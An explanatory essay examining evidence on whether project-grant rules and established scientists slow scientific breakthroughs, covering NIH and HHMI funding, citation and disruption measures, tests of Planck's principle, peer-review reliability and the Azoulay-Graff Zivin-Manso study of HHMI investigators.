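# Do funding rules and dominant scientists slow breakthroughs? The evidence, and what it says about AI alignment research

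## How research is funded and how breakthroughs are measured

Most academic scientists depend on outside money, and other scientists usually advise on who gets it. The US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest funder of the life sciences and paid out $35.3 billion in grants in the 2025 fiscal year. Many scientists believe this system slows discovery, because reviewers prefer safe proposals and established figures favour their own approaches. Others blame a shortage of gifted people, or say the remaining problems are harder because earlier generations solved the easier ones. People now have the same argument about AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend and is a much younger field with its own funders and leading figures.

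### How a scientist wins a project grant

A project grant funds a specified piece of research with stated aims, usually for three to five years. NIH's standard project grant is called the R01, and many other agencies have copied the procedure behind it.

A scientist applying to NIH writes a proposal, often with three aims, and supports it with preliminary data, early results that suggest the plan will work. NIH sends the proposal to a study section, a review panel of scientists from related fields. At least three panel members write critiques and give scores from 1 (the best) to 9, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). At its meeting, the panel has normally discussed only the better-scoring half of proposals, but NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* lowers the share to 30–35% for most meetings. After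 the discussion, every member scores the proposal, and NIH averages the scores and multiplies by ten, so an average of 2.3 becomes 23. An R01 application also gets a percentile, which is roughly the percentage of that panel's applications over the past year with a better score, according to the University of Arizona's guidance for applicants.

After the panel scores a proposal, an advisory council of scientists and members of the public reviews the results, staff draw up a funding plan, and the director of one of NIH's institutes decides what to fund. For years these later steps made little difference to the outcome. About half the institutes set a payline, a cut-off score or percentile, and funded most of the proposals that fell within it. NIH (2025) dropped paylines from January 2026, and directors now weigh the scores against priorities and budgets. In August 2026 NIH also proposed to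 stop reporting the overall score, so that even directors would see only whether a proposal was "most competitive", "competitive" or not discussed. Research on NIH grants awarded before 2026 therefore concerns a system in which the panel's score settled most cases.

NIH's written review criteria favour ambitious research. In its training slides, NIH (2025) tells reviewers to let the importance of the research, which includes its novelty, set a ceiling on the overall score. Doubts about feasibility can lower the score, but even a flawless method can't raise it above that ceiling. The slides also include the instruction "Don't be risk averse". Panels may behave differently in practice. In their 2012 essay *NIH Peer Review*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso report that most observers think panels give preliminary data a great deal of weight. They write that it was not unusual for an applicant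 to have finished two of the three aims before applying. The grant then rewards research already done, and the money funds preliminary data for the next application. This suits established laboratories, but newcomers have no earlier grant to draw on.

The success rate for R01s and equivalent grants has also fallen, from 21.6% in 2023 to 18.7% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). Over those years, applications rose from 35,072 to 42,022, while new and renewed awards fell from 7,592 to 5,471.

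When a grant runs out, the scientist can compete for a renewal, and reviewers look at the progress made in the last period. Azoulay and his co-authors describe renewal as not very forgiving of failure. They give the example of the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who took a risk that succeeded. In 1980 he asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH funded him but advised him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, had strong results within four years, won his renewal, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. Scientists who took similar risks and failed are less likely to have their stories told, so his case doesn't show how often such risks succeed.

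### Money for people instead of projects

Investigator funding goes to a person rather than a project, usually for longer and with freedom to change direction. The best-known funder of this kind is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US foundation. HHMI employs its investigators, paying their salaries and research budgets while they stay at their own universities. Terms last seven years, and investigators can renew them indefinitely if they pass a review.

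When an idea fails, an HHMI investigator can drop the plan that won the appointment and start on something else. Azoulay and colleagues judge that an R01 holder who spends the grant on a substantially different project puts their career at risk. At the time they wrote, HHMI also kept funding investigators for two years after they lost the appointment, which gave them time to find other money before their laboratories had to close.

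HHMI investigators also get more money. UMass (2024) put the award at roughly $11 million over seven years, or about $1.6 million a year. The average R01-equivalent award in 2025 was $664,005, and even that figure includes some awards that NIH paid several years ahead. The comparison is rough, since the HHMI sum covers a salary and many scientists hold several grants at once. But any comparison of the two groups combines the effects of freedom, time and money, which are hard to separate.

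### Three explanations for slow progress

When a field produces fewer breakthroughs than people hoped, one explanation is that its institutions steer able people away from bold work. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) make this case in *Funding Breakthrough Research*. Governments want results they can point to soon, and universities judge people on citations over short periods. Tenure comes later and to fewer people than it used to, and many American biomedical scientists have to raise their own salaries from grants. Someone in that position will sensibly pick a project that is sure to yield something within three years.

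Another explanation is that very few people can do this kind of work, and most of them already have funding. Azoulay and his co-authors, who want NIH to change, partly concede this. They think talent for exploratory research is probably scarce and warn that results from HHMI's hand-picked scientists may not carry over to ordinary applicants.

Or the remaining problems may be harder. Knowledge accumulates, so each generation has to study longer before it can discover anything new, an effect the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge.

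The three explanations come apart when something changes:

| If the cause is... | More money, same rules | More able people, same rules | New rules, same money and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions that discourage bold work | More research of the usual kind | Newcomers learn to write safe proposals too | More breakthroughs, and more failures |
| Too few able people | Little gain once the best people have funding | More breakthroughs | Little gain, except where the old rules kept able people out |
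| Harder problems | Some gain, at a rising price per discovery | Some gain, but less from each person than before | A modest gain at most, and the price per discovery keeps rising |

Each of these cases isolates one problem, but a real field could have all three at once. It is then useful to identify the binding constraint, which is the input whose increase would speed progress most because the others are not yet in short supply.

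Clean tests are rare, partly because the effects of money and rules are hard to separate. In 2025, NIH's spending on R01-equivalent grants rose by 4.1%, but the number of new awards fell by more than a fifth. NIH thinks one likely reason for the drop is that it paid upfront for more of its awards' later years. This change in payment timing probably helped make competition much harsher even as spending grew, and harsher competition should make applicants more cautious.

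The same fact can also have two explanations. Between 1965 and 2005, the average time from a scientist's final degree to a first R01 rose from 7.25 years to 12.8. The cause could be the burden of knowledge, which means people need longer to train, or it could equally be the panels' preference for preliminary data. Azoulay and colleagues followed 97,034 medical school faculty members and found that recent graduates were slower to win a first R01 than earlier ones, even though some of them started out while NIH's budget was doubling. They conclude that institutions are at least partly responsible. That seems fair, though it remains unclear how much of the delay institutions caused.

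### How researchers approximate a breakthrough

People can identify a breakthrough only well after it happens, and experts have to agree that it was one. So researchers who compare thousands of scientists use proxy measures that a computer can calculate.

The simplest measure is the citation percentile. A top 1% paper has more citations than 99% of the papers from the same year. Papers are compared within a year because older ones have had longer to collect citations. But this makes the measure relative. If two million papers appear in a year, about 20,000 of them are top 1% papers, however many breakthroughs there were. Counting top 1% papers can therefore help compare groups of scientists, but can't show whether science as a whole is slowing down. Papers can also be highly cited for being useful, such as by describing a handy method, without being breakthroughs. Franzoni and Veugelers describe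 a 2017 study by Wang and colleagues, who found that highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited, but also more likely to attract few citations or none, and slower to reach the top. A count taken after three years would miss many of the novel papers that eventually succeed.

Novelty measures don't require waiting for citations. They gauge how far a paper or proposal uses new ideas or new combinations of ideas. Some researchers look at the keywords that the US National Library of Medicine maintains for biomedical papers, and check how recently each keyword came into use or whether a pair of them has ever appeared together. Others look for journals that no earlier paper had cited together. A newer approach searches titles and abstracts for words and phrases that nobody had used before. Researchers can even apply these measures to a grant proposal before anyone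 has decided to fund it, which makes them the natural tool for testing how reviewers treat novel proposals.

A novel paper can still be wrong or useless, and an important result written in familiar vocabulary will score low on novelty. Novelty is also distinct from risk, the uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. For example, an unusual pairing of two reliable techniques is novel but fairly safe. Trying to solve a famous old problem with standard tools is fairly risky, even though it is not novel.

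The disruption index tries to capture what a paper did to the work before it. It sorts later papers into three groups. F is the number that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The score is

(F − B) / (F + B + R)

and runs from −1 to 1. Take a paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2. The score is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4. Most later authors cited the paper without going back to its sources, which supporters of the index read as a sign that it replaced them. A strongly negative score suggests a paper that built on its predecessors and kept them in use.

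R can distort the score. If R rises from 2 to 40, as happens when a paper cites something famous, the score drops from 0.4 to about 0.08. But if F and B are swapped, the same increase raises the score from −0.4 to about −0.08, so extra citations to the predecessors improve the paper's score when they should lower it. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) reviews this fault and several others. Scores can also take years to settle, and a paper whose references are missing from the database can get a perfect 1.

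It is unclear whether the index identifies great papers. Leibel and Bornmann report one comparison in which 877 Nobel-winning papers ranked, on average, among the most disruptive 2%. Another comparison found no difference between 557 Nobel papers and 557 others from the same journals. In a third test, on physics, milestone papers averaged the 63.9th percentile on the standard index, while review articles, which summarise existing work, averaged 64.8. A stricter version of the index, with a higher bar for what counts as citing the predecessors, separated the two groups much better, with averages of 83.6 for milestone papers and 59.0 for reviews.

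Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They point out that three citing papers are enough for a score of 0.33. In the data behind a 2026 article on scientists' ages, they found that the countries with the largest shares of positive scores were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), while China's share was 26.9%. They suspect that the index reflects referencing habits, such as citing local sources instead of international ones.

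A crude index can still be useful for averages over millions of papers if its errors are similar in the groups being compared. The country figures suggest that they aren't. Researchers dispute whether such errors also explain the fall in average disruption since the mid-twentieth century. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that they do, and *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) argues that they don't.

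### Separating the effect of funding from the choice of people

Even with a perfect measure of breakthroughs, it would be hard to tell how much funding helps, because funders choose people who look promising and would probably have done well anyway. A difference in results that comes from who was chosen, rather than from the funding, is called a selection effect.

The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in a similar untreated group over the same period. Suppose a foundation frees 50 scientists from project grants, and their average number of top 1% papers rises from 3 in the five years before to 5 in the five years after. In a comparison group that stayed on project grants, the average rises from 2 to 3. Comparing the two groups only afterwards gives a difference of 2 papers, but this overstates the effect because the foundation's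 scientists were already ahead by 1 beforehand. Comparing the foundation's scientists with their own past also gives 2, but the comparison group's rise suggests that 1 of those papers would have come anyway. The difference-in-differences estimate is (5 − 3) − (3 − 2) = 1 extra paper per scientist.

That answer assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the money. Researchers check whether the groups were changing at the same rate beforehand, and they pick comparison scientists who resemble the chosen ones, as Azoulay and colleagues report for their study comparing HHMI investigators with NIH-funded prizewinners. Neither step rules out the possibility that a foundation is good at spotting scientists who are about to improve sharply, since matching can only balance characteristics that have been recorded.

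The comparison can also mislead because rejection may change how the losing applicants work. Franzoni and Veugelers describe an analysis of the European Research Council, a large public funder, in which winning a grant seemed to make early-career scientists' work more novel. Part of the gap arose because the losers cut back on highly novel research after their rejection, perhaps to prepare a safer application. In the imaginary example, if the foundation's scientists had stayed at 3 papers and the others had dropped from 2 to 1, the method would still give an effect of 1. Choosing winners at random would deal with the selection effect, but it would not stop the losers from turning to safer research afterwards. Azoulay and colleagues urged NIH to run randomised trials of its own funding reforms.

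## 1949 to 2008: Planck's remark, first tests and early complaints about grant review

The best-known claim that established scientists hold back their fields comes from the physicist Max Planck, who started quantum theory in 1900. In *A Scientific Autobiography*, published in English in 1949, two years after his death, Planck wrote that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but because they eventually die "and a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". People usually paraphrase this as "science advances one funeral at a time".

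Planck claimed both that established scientists don't change their minds and that a field has to wait for them to die. Only the second claim would mean that discovery suffers, because a few stubborn scientists could refuse to change their minds without slowing the field.

### The dispute behind the remark

Planck's remark came from a dispute about heat, not quantum theory. In his 1879 dissertation he argued that when heat flows from a hot body to a cold one, nothing can fully restore the original state of the world. A sinking weight is different, since without friction it could lift an equal weight by the same distance. Supporters of a rival school called energetics treated the two processes as alike and saw no need for a separate concept of irreversibility. Planck recalls that he could not get a hearing against the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach. Older physicists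 had not helped him either. Gustav Kirchhoff rejected the dissertation's argument, Hermann von Helmholtz probably never read it, and Rudolf Clausius, whose work it built on, didn't answer Planck's letters.

Planck turned out to be right about heat, but his own account doesn't fit the lesson he drew very well. He writes that physicists came round because Ludwig Boltzmann explained irreversibility through the behaviour of atoms, and that the outcome would have been the same without Planck. So a better argument seems to account for much of the change in opinion. Boltzmann was fourteen years older than Planck. Ostwald, who was only five years older than Planck, accepted atoms by 1909 and lived until 1932.

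Planck had also resisted a new theory himself. He admits he had been indifferent and even somewhat hostile to atomic theory, and he approved a paper in which his pupil Ernst Zermelo attacked a gap in Boltzmann's proof. By the end of 1900, when he was 42, he was using Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability to explain his own law of radiation.

Physicists also accepted that law without its opponents having to die first. Planck presented the formula in Berlin on October 19, 1900, and the next morning Heinrich Rubens told him that it matched his measurements. Two other experimenters thought they had found discrepancies, but withdrew their objections after tracing them to a calculation error. Rubens could check the formula against data overnight, whereas the argument over irreversibility was largely about concepts and went on for years.

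### Kuhn's defence of resistance

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), quoted Planck's remark beside a similar one by Charles Darwin, who did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and placed his hopes in young ones. Kuhn also noted that Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death, and that the chemist Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory.

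Kuhn nevertheless thought such resistance was a normal part of science. Scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared framework that defines which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. Kuhn called this everyday work normal science. It depends on scientists' confidence that the paradigm will eventually solve its remaining problems. Without that confidence, nobody would apply the paradigm thoroughly enough to find out where it fails.

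New theories also tend to start out weak. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, so an astronomer who rejected it early on had a reasonable case. Kuhn thought most opponents could be persuaded, although he expected some older scientists to hold out indefinitely. One of his examples is the wave theory of light. Siméon Poisson, who opposed it, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Augustin Fresnel then showed that the spot was there, and opposition in France collapsed.

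This is a good defence of scientists who are stubborn in an argument, but a weaker one of those who also hand out jobs and grants, because an applicant they reject may never get to do the experiment that would settle the matter. Kuhn also picked his examples to illustrate a point, so they can't show how common lifelong resistance is.

### Did older scientists hold out longer?

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Darwin's prediction in *Planck's Principle* (1978), using letters and publications left by Victorian scientists. They compared the ages of British scientists who were active when *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859 with how soon each accepted evolution. Most had accepted it by 1869, and among these converts age was unrelated to how quickly they accepted it. The small minority who held out after 1869 were almost ten years older on average. Planck was therefore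 partly right about who the last opponents would be, but most scientists had accepted evolution while those opponents still held out.

Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker returned to the question in *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995). Fischer, in *Max Planck on innovation and age* (2023), cites their work for a sample of 78 scientists, whose written opinions from 1859 to 1869 showed no effect of age on accepting evolution. In a sample this small, the correlation between age and delay has to reach about 0.22 before a standard test can tell it from chance, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

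Evolution was also the easier part of Darwin's theory to accept. Many biologists doubted natural selection, the mechanism he proposed, well into the twentieth century.

Gorham's *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (1991) concerns the physicist James Jeans, who defended classical physics against quantum theory and then changed his mind in his thirties. His case is a counterexample to the idea that opponents never convert, but we can't infer from one case how many did.

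Peter Messeri's *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988) followed the publications of 96 North American earth scientists through the arrival of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of moving plates. Messeri recorded the year each scientist began to assume in their work that continents move. Those who did so by 1963, when most geologists still thought the idea was wrong, were on average about nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. The gap narrowed and then reversed only after strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967.

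Messeri argues that backing a disreputable theory is dangerous for someone without a secure career, so senior scientists can take the risk and younger ones join once it has passed. He points to a similar pattern in chemistry, where the first converts to the oxygen theory were middle-aged men close to Antoine Lavoisier, and younger chemists joined in greater numbers later. If he is right, career insecurity is a bigger concern than age, and funding rules strongly affect how secure a career is.

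Overall, the early tests gave Planck's remark little support. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, cite the 1978, 1991 and 1995 papers and conclude that the idea that established scientists are slow to accept new theories has found little support when tested. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier likewise notes that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook material in about a dozen years.

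But these were all successful revolutions, so the sample excludes any idea that senior scientists managed to bury. Azoulay and colleagues also argue in the 2019 paper that once a revolutionary theory has emerged, ignoring it becomes extremely damaging. In most research, the evidence is less overwhelming. Scientists working in a settled framework compete over which of several plausible approaches deserves attention, and a dominant figure's preferences may matter much more there.

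The tests also measured what people believed, but the worry about dominant scientists is largely about what they control. A professor who accepts evolution can still turn down a younger colleague's grant application.

Later evidence on ordinary research fits Planck's remark better. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were also more likely to try newer ideas. Pittwire (2026) reports a study by researchers at Pittsburgh and Chicago in which older scientists produced fewer disruptive ideas, though how to measure disruption is disputed. Neither study shows that older scientists stop others from pursuing new ideas.

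### A second review of 150 grant proposals

Control over money was easier to study directly. Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon ran an experiment with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, and published the results as *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981). NSF posted proposals to reviewers, and a programme director decided which to fund after seeing their ratings and comments. Some programmes, including economics, also used panels.

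The researchers took 50 recent proposals each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded half of them. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then had new reviewers rate all 150. Both rounds averaged slightly under four reviewers per proposal. The researchers ranked each field's proposals by average rating in each round, and counted a "reversal" when a proposal was in the top half of one list and the bottom half of the other.

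They found reversals in about 25% of cases. In a field with 25 winners, roughly six would have lost their grants to rejected applicants. Identical rankings would give no reversals and unrelated rankings would give about 50%, so the result is halfway between perfect agreement and chance. They concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on "the luck of the reviewer draw". Science News reported this under the headline *Luck Is 50% of the Peer Review Process* (1981), which could easily lead readers to think that half of all decisions were wrong.

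Stevan Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought the experiment's authors had overdramatised useful data. The two sets of average ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, which is respectable, and counting reversals added no information. Nobody in the second round made an actual funding decision. The second set of reviewers knew that their ratings had no consequences, and they gave ratings about 7% lower. The experiment compared only ratings, although NSF's programme directors insisted that they relied heavily on the written comments. For economics, it also left out the panel stage.

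Harnad's more constructive point is that more reviewers would reduce the luck. The usual formula for this is

new correlation = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the present correlation and k is how many times more reviewers each round uses. With r = 0.62 and four times as many reviewers, it gives 2.48 / 2.86, or about 0.87. If ratings follow a bell curve, the expected share of reversals would fall from about 29% to 17%. That would be a real improvement, but it would take around sixteen reviewers per proposal, and one in six proposals would still change sides.

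Harnad also objected to treating disagreement between reviewers as randomness. Two experts can have good reasons for reaching different verdicts on unfinished science, and NSF's directors sometimes asked for extra reviews when the first ones conflicted. This seems right, but if the verdict depends on which reasonable expert reviews the proposal, the applicant's success still depends on chance.

These results don't settle whether reviewers are conservative. The experiment found no sign that NSF had chosen a skewed set of reviewers. In an earlier phase of the project, on about 1,200 proposals, the Coles had also found little relation between funding decisions and an applicant's seniority, institutional prestige or past funding. That counts against the simplest version of the complaint, that established scientists fund their friends. But a repeat review detects only differences between reviewers,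 so it would miss a prejudice they all share. If every expert in a field disliked bold proposals, both groups would mark them down and the experiment would record agreement. To find such a prejudice, researchers would have to compare proposals' scores with their novelty and risk, which experimenters began to do only much later.

### What Capecchi's gamble can prove

For many biomedical researchers, the strongest evidence that grant review was conservative was personal experience. The most famous case was that of Mario Capecchi, who decided in 1980 to pursue gene targeting against his reviewers' advice. He later called this "a big gamble", as Azoulay and colleagues quote in their 2012 essay on NIH. Capecchi wrote that without strong data in time, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers' critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow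 our advice." He shared the 2007 Nobel Prize with Oliver Smithies and Martin Evans for the techniques behind knockout mice, in which researchers disable a chosen gene to find out what it does.

One success doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, because they had said that the method was very unlikely to work, not that it was impossible. If 100 scientists each ignored similar advice, with a 5% chance of success, about five would succeed, and one or two might end up giving lectures about it. The rest would lose their grants, and some would leave research. Anyone who heard only the lectures would think that reviewers have terrible judgement, even though the reviewers in this example were right about the odds.

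The reviewers might still have been wrong to advise against it. A 5% chance of something as valuable as gene targeting could be worth far more than two safe projects. But to know whether NIH was rejecting too many such projects, someone would have to count the failures and what they cost, along with the scientists who took the advice and dropped an idea that would have worked. Those scientists are the hardest to find, because abandoned projects leave few records.

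The case is also awkward for critics of project grants because NIH did pay for the work. Capecchi moved the money to the project his reviewers disliked, and nobody stopped him. The rules were looser in practice than on paper, at least for a scientist willing to risk his laboratory on the result. But they gave him no protection if the project failed, and we don't know how many others considered the same risk and decided against it.

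By 2008, many biomedical researchers believed that study sections pushed them towards safe extensions of earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues cite such complaints from 2005 onwards, and ask whether they reflected more than the frustration of applicants NIH had rejected. The available evidence couldn't answer that, because researchers needed to follow scientists with similar records under different funding rules and count their failures as well as their prizes. They also needed fields that had lost a dominant figure for reasons unrelated to the state of the research, so that they could test Planck's idea in ordinary science.

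## 2009 to 2011: investigators funded for the long term compared with holders of project grants

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists under two sets of funding rules, HHMI investigators and those who relied on NIH grants. They first circulated their results in 2009. They chose their measures to test Manso's theory about when it makes sense to try a new method.

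### Why exploration needs room for failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) distinguishes exploitation (repeating a method with a known success rate) from exploration (trying a method whose success rate is unknown). The new method is less likely to succeed on the first try, but it can still be worth trying, because someone can keep using it if it works and return to the old one if it doesn't.

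Suppose a scientist has six years of work ahead. The known method succeeds in half of all years. The new method has a 20% chance of working. If it works, it succeeds every year, and otherwise it never does, so a single year is enough to find out. Sticking with the known method gives 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 expected successes. Trying the new one first, and switching back if it fails, gives

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (5 × 0.5) = 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.2

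The scientist should therefore try it, even though it will probably fail.

Now suppose the funder withdraws support after a failed first year. The known method gives 0.5 × (1 + 5 × 0.5) = 1.75, because half the time the scientist fails in the first year and gets no further chances. The new method gives 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. A sensible scientist now avoids the new method, even though the science hasn't changed.

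Other rules can have the same effect. Azoulay and colleagues extend the model to a researcher who must stay with the project they proposed. In the example, a researcher tied to the new method for six years gets 1.2 successes, compared with 3.0 for the known method. A short grant also discourages exploration because it leaves less time to benefit from a discovery. The new method is worth trying only if its chance of working is at least the figure in the last column.

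| Funding rule | Known method | New method | Chance of working needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years, free to switch | 3.0 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Three years, free to switch | 1.5 | 1.4 | 25% |
| Six years, but a failed first year ends funding | 1.75 | 1.2 | 29% |
| Six years, no switching | 3.0 | 1.2 | 50% |

The exact thresholds depend on the invented numbers. But Azoulay and colleagues prove that, in their model, being free to switch rather than tied to a project leads some people to explore who otherwise would not, and stops no one from exploring.

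People may also do very little work, so Manso adds shirking as a third option and asks which contract would get someone to explore. The best contract tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails, because an early success is weak evidence that a person tried anything new. Prompt feedback also helps, because it lets people give up on bad ideas sooner.

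Manso argues that the threat of losing a job or grant discourages idleness but also pushes people towards conventional methods. Either effect can be larger, so it can sometimes make sense for funders to cut someone off. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain why it is hard to encourage both effort and risk-taking. A project may fail because the scientist took a risk or because they made little effort, so rewards that encourage hard work tend to discourage risk. HHMI can probably tolerate more failure than most funders because it picks people who have already run a productive laboratory.

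Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory game about running a lemonade stand. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 80% of players whose contract forgave early failure and rewarded later success ended the game with the best location for their stand, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those on ordinary performance pay. This is good evidence that the incentives can work as Manso describes, but a game can't show how large the effect would be on scientists with laboratories and careers to protect.

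### HHMI's terms and NIH's

HHMI's rules happened to resemble the contract in Manso's theory, while the R01's differed from it in most respects. The terms below come from Azoulay and colleagues' description of the period they studied.

| | NIH R01 | HHMI investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Length of term | Three years in the authors' summary, though many grants ran for four or five | Five years for most; three or seven for some, depending on academic rank |
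| Purpose of the money | A particular project | The person's research, whatever direction it takes |
| First review | Like any other review | Fairly lax |
| After an unsuccessful review | Funding ends | Two more years of funding as the appointment winds down |
| Material for reviewers | A detailed plan and a full list of achievements | Five papers and a short proposal |
| Duration of review | At least three months | Six weeks |
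| Feedback | Written critiques of uneven quality | Questions from leading scientists, and annual meetings with other investigators |

HHMI investigators published an average of 29 papers in their first five years. Because of the five-paper limit, most of these never reached the reviewers, so a run of minor results would not have helped an investigator much.

The difference in length has since changed. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) reports that an R01 period lasts four to five years and that scientists usually start applying for renewal about a year before the money runs out. HHMI's terms have also lengthened, to seven years.

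Azoulay and colleagues checked whether HHMI treated early failure gently. At the first review, 15.5% of investigators lost their appointments, and 28.3% of those who stayed lost theirs at the second. The number of papers an investigator had published made no detectable difference to the first decision, and neither did the number of highly cited papers. At the second review, each additional paper in the top 1% by citations raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points, roughly twice the effect of an additional paper of any kind. So HHMI became more demanding over time, as the theory recommends.

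### Finding scientists to compare

The study compares 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes from the Pew, Searle, Beckman, Packard and Rita Allen programmes. Candidates who narrowly missed an HHMI appointment would have been the ideal comparison group, but the researchers had no information on them. The prizes are prestigious, but they are one-time awards worth about 35% of a typical R01, so the winners still needed other grants, mostly from NIH.

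Senior scientists chose both groups in similar contests, looking for people with exceptional promise rather than judging a single project. But the prize juries chose scientists who had just started their own laboratories, while HHMI usually waited until candidates were close to tenure. By then, HHMI could look for a "big hit" that a candidate had published without their former mentor. Unsurprisingly, the HHMI group was already well ahead before appointment, with an average of 8.5 top 1% papers each, against 3.7 for the prizewinners.

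To make the groups more alike, the authors estimated how likely each scientist was to become an HHMI investigator, given their record beforehand. They used the number of highly cited papers from the scientist's own laboratory, NIH funding, career age, gender, degree and type of laboratory. They then gave each prizewinner a weight of

p / (1 − p)

where p is that estimated probability. A prizewinner with a 10% chance of appointment counts as about 0.11 of a person, one with a 50% chance counts as 1, and one with an 80% chance counts as 4. The comparison therefore relies mostly on prizewinners who looked like HHMI investigators but didn't become one.

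Weighting can't help when nobody in the other group is similar, so the authors dropped four HHMI investigators whose records were too strong to match with any prizewinner's. They also dropped 45 prizewinners who had almost no chance of appointment, mostly because they hadn't published an influential paper from their own laboratory. That left 69 investigators and 348 prizewinners. The preferred estimates use a weighted difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group's output changed between 1986–1994 and 1998–2006. This also removes the effect of any lasting difference between individuals, such as ambition.

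### More of the most cited papers, after a slow start

The preferred estimate is that HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output by 39%, with a larger increase for more highly cited papers. The simpler methods produce noticeably different estimates.

| Papers | Simple comparison of groups | Difference-in-differences without weights | Weighted difference-in-differences (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
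| All | +52% | +19% | +39% |
| Top 25% by citations | +67% | +24% | +31% |
| Top 5% | +108% | +34% | +55% |
| Top 1% | +162% | +44% | +97% |

The simple comparison overstates HHMI's effect because HHMI chose people who were already doing well. The unweighted difference-in-differences may understate it, because HHMI tended to appoint people who had just had an unusually productive few years, and a high starting point makes later growth look smaller. The weighted method is a reasonable answer to both problems, but its estimates are imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% interval for top 1% papers of roughly 23% to 215%. The evidence that the HHMI group pulled ahead is fairly strong, but it is much less certain that the group doubled its output of top papers.

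People repeating the figure have also changed its meaning. *We Need a New Science of Progress*, an essay quoted on the blog Nintil, says HHMI's grants made scientists "96 percent more likely to produce breakthrough work". The 96 percent was an estimate of the increase in the number of highly cited papers, and most scientists in both groups had already published at least one of those.

For about three years after appointment, the two groups published at much the same rate. The prizewinners may have published slightly more top 5% papers, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so an evaluation after three years would have found no advantage. In interviews with eight current and former investigators, some said they had waited until their first renewal before trying something different, while others had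 been eager to start on a new disease or organism.

The authors also measured how much the scientists changed what they studied, by checking how many of the keywords on a scientist's later papers had already appeared on the earlier ones. They report that this overlap was about 10% lower for HHMI investigators. The unadjusted averages are further apart, at 8.5% and 10.4%. A wider range of journals cited the HHMI investigators' papers. The keywords on those papers were also newer, but only by around 3%, or less than a year, as keywords in these fields were about 23 years old on average. HHMI investigators seem to have moved to new topics somewhat more often than the prizewinners did, but few can have left their fields.

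NIH's panels gave the HHMI investigators worse scores than their citation records would suggest. HHMI investigators could still apply for NIH grants, and between 2003 and 2008 they submitted an average of 3.2 R01 applications each, compared with 5.1 for the prizewinners. On NIH's scale at the time, where 100 was the best score and 500 the worst, their applications averaged 178 and the prizewinners' averaged 162. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that NIH review discourages exploration, and later work on R01 renewals also points to a penalty for risk. But Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may have been worse because people with secure funding put less work into their applications.

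### Did the terms cause the difference?

HHMI may have been good at spotting people whose best work was about to come. Its jury read about each candidate's future plans, which the weighting couldn't account for. The authors reply that HHMI investigators and similar prizewinners had been publishing at similar rates before the appointments, and that the same sort of senior scientists sat on the HHMI and prize juries. They doubt that HHMI's jury was better at recognising people who were about to branch out. Their doubt seems plausible, but HHMI's jury chose several years later in the candidates' careers and had more evidence to judge them by. Franzoni and Veugelers still consider it unclear whether the results come from HHMI's selection or the terms of its funding.

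The most interesting evidence against selection is that HHMI investigators also had more failures. For each scientist, the researchers found the least-cited paper from before the appointment, relative to other papers of its year, and counted every later paper that did even worse as a flop. Hits were later papers that beat the scientist's previous best. The biologist Iva Greenwald, whom HHMI appointed in 1994, had published nothing below the 52nd percentile. Over the next twelve years, she published three papers below it, which counted as flops, and also had three hits.

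The paper reports 35% more flops among HHMI investigators than among prizewinners. If HHMI had only picked better scientists without changing how they worked, their flops should have become rarer. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they took bigger risks.

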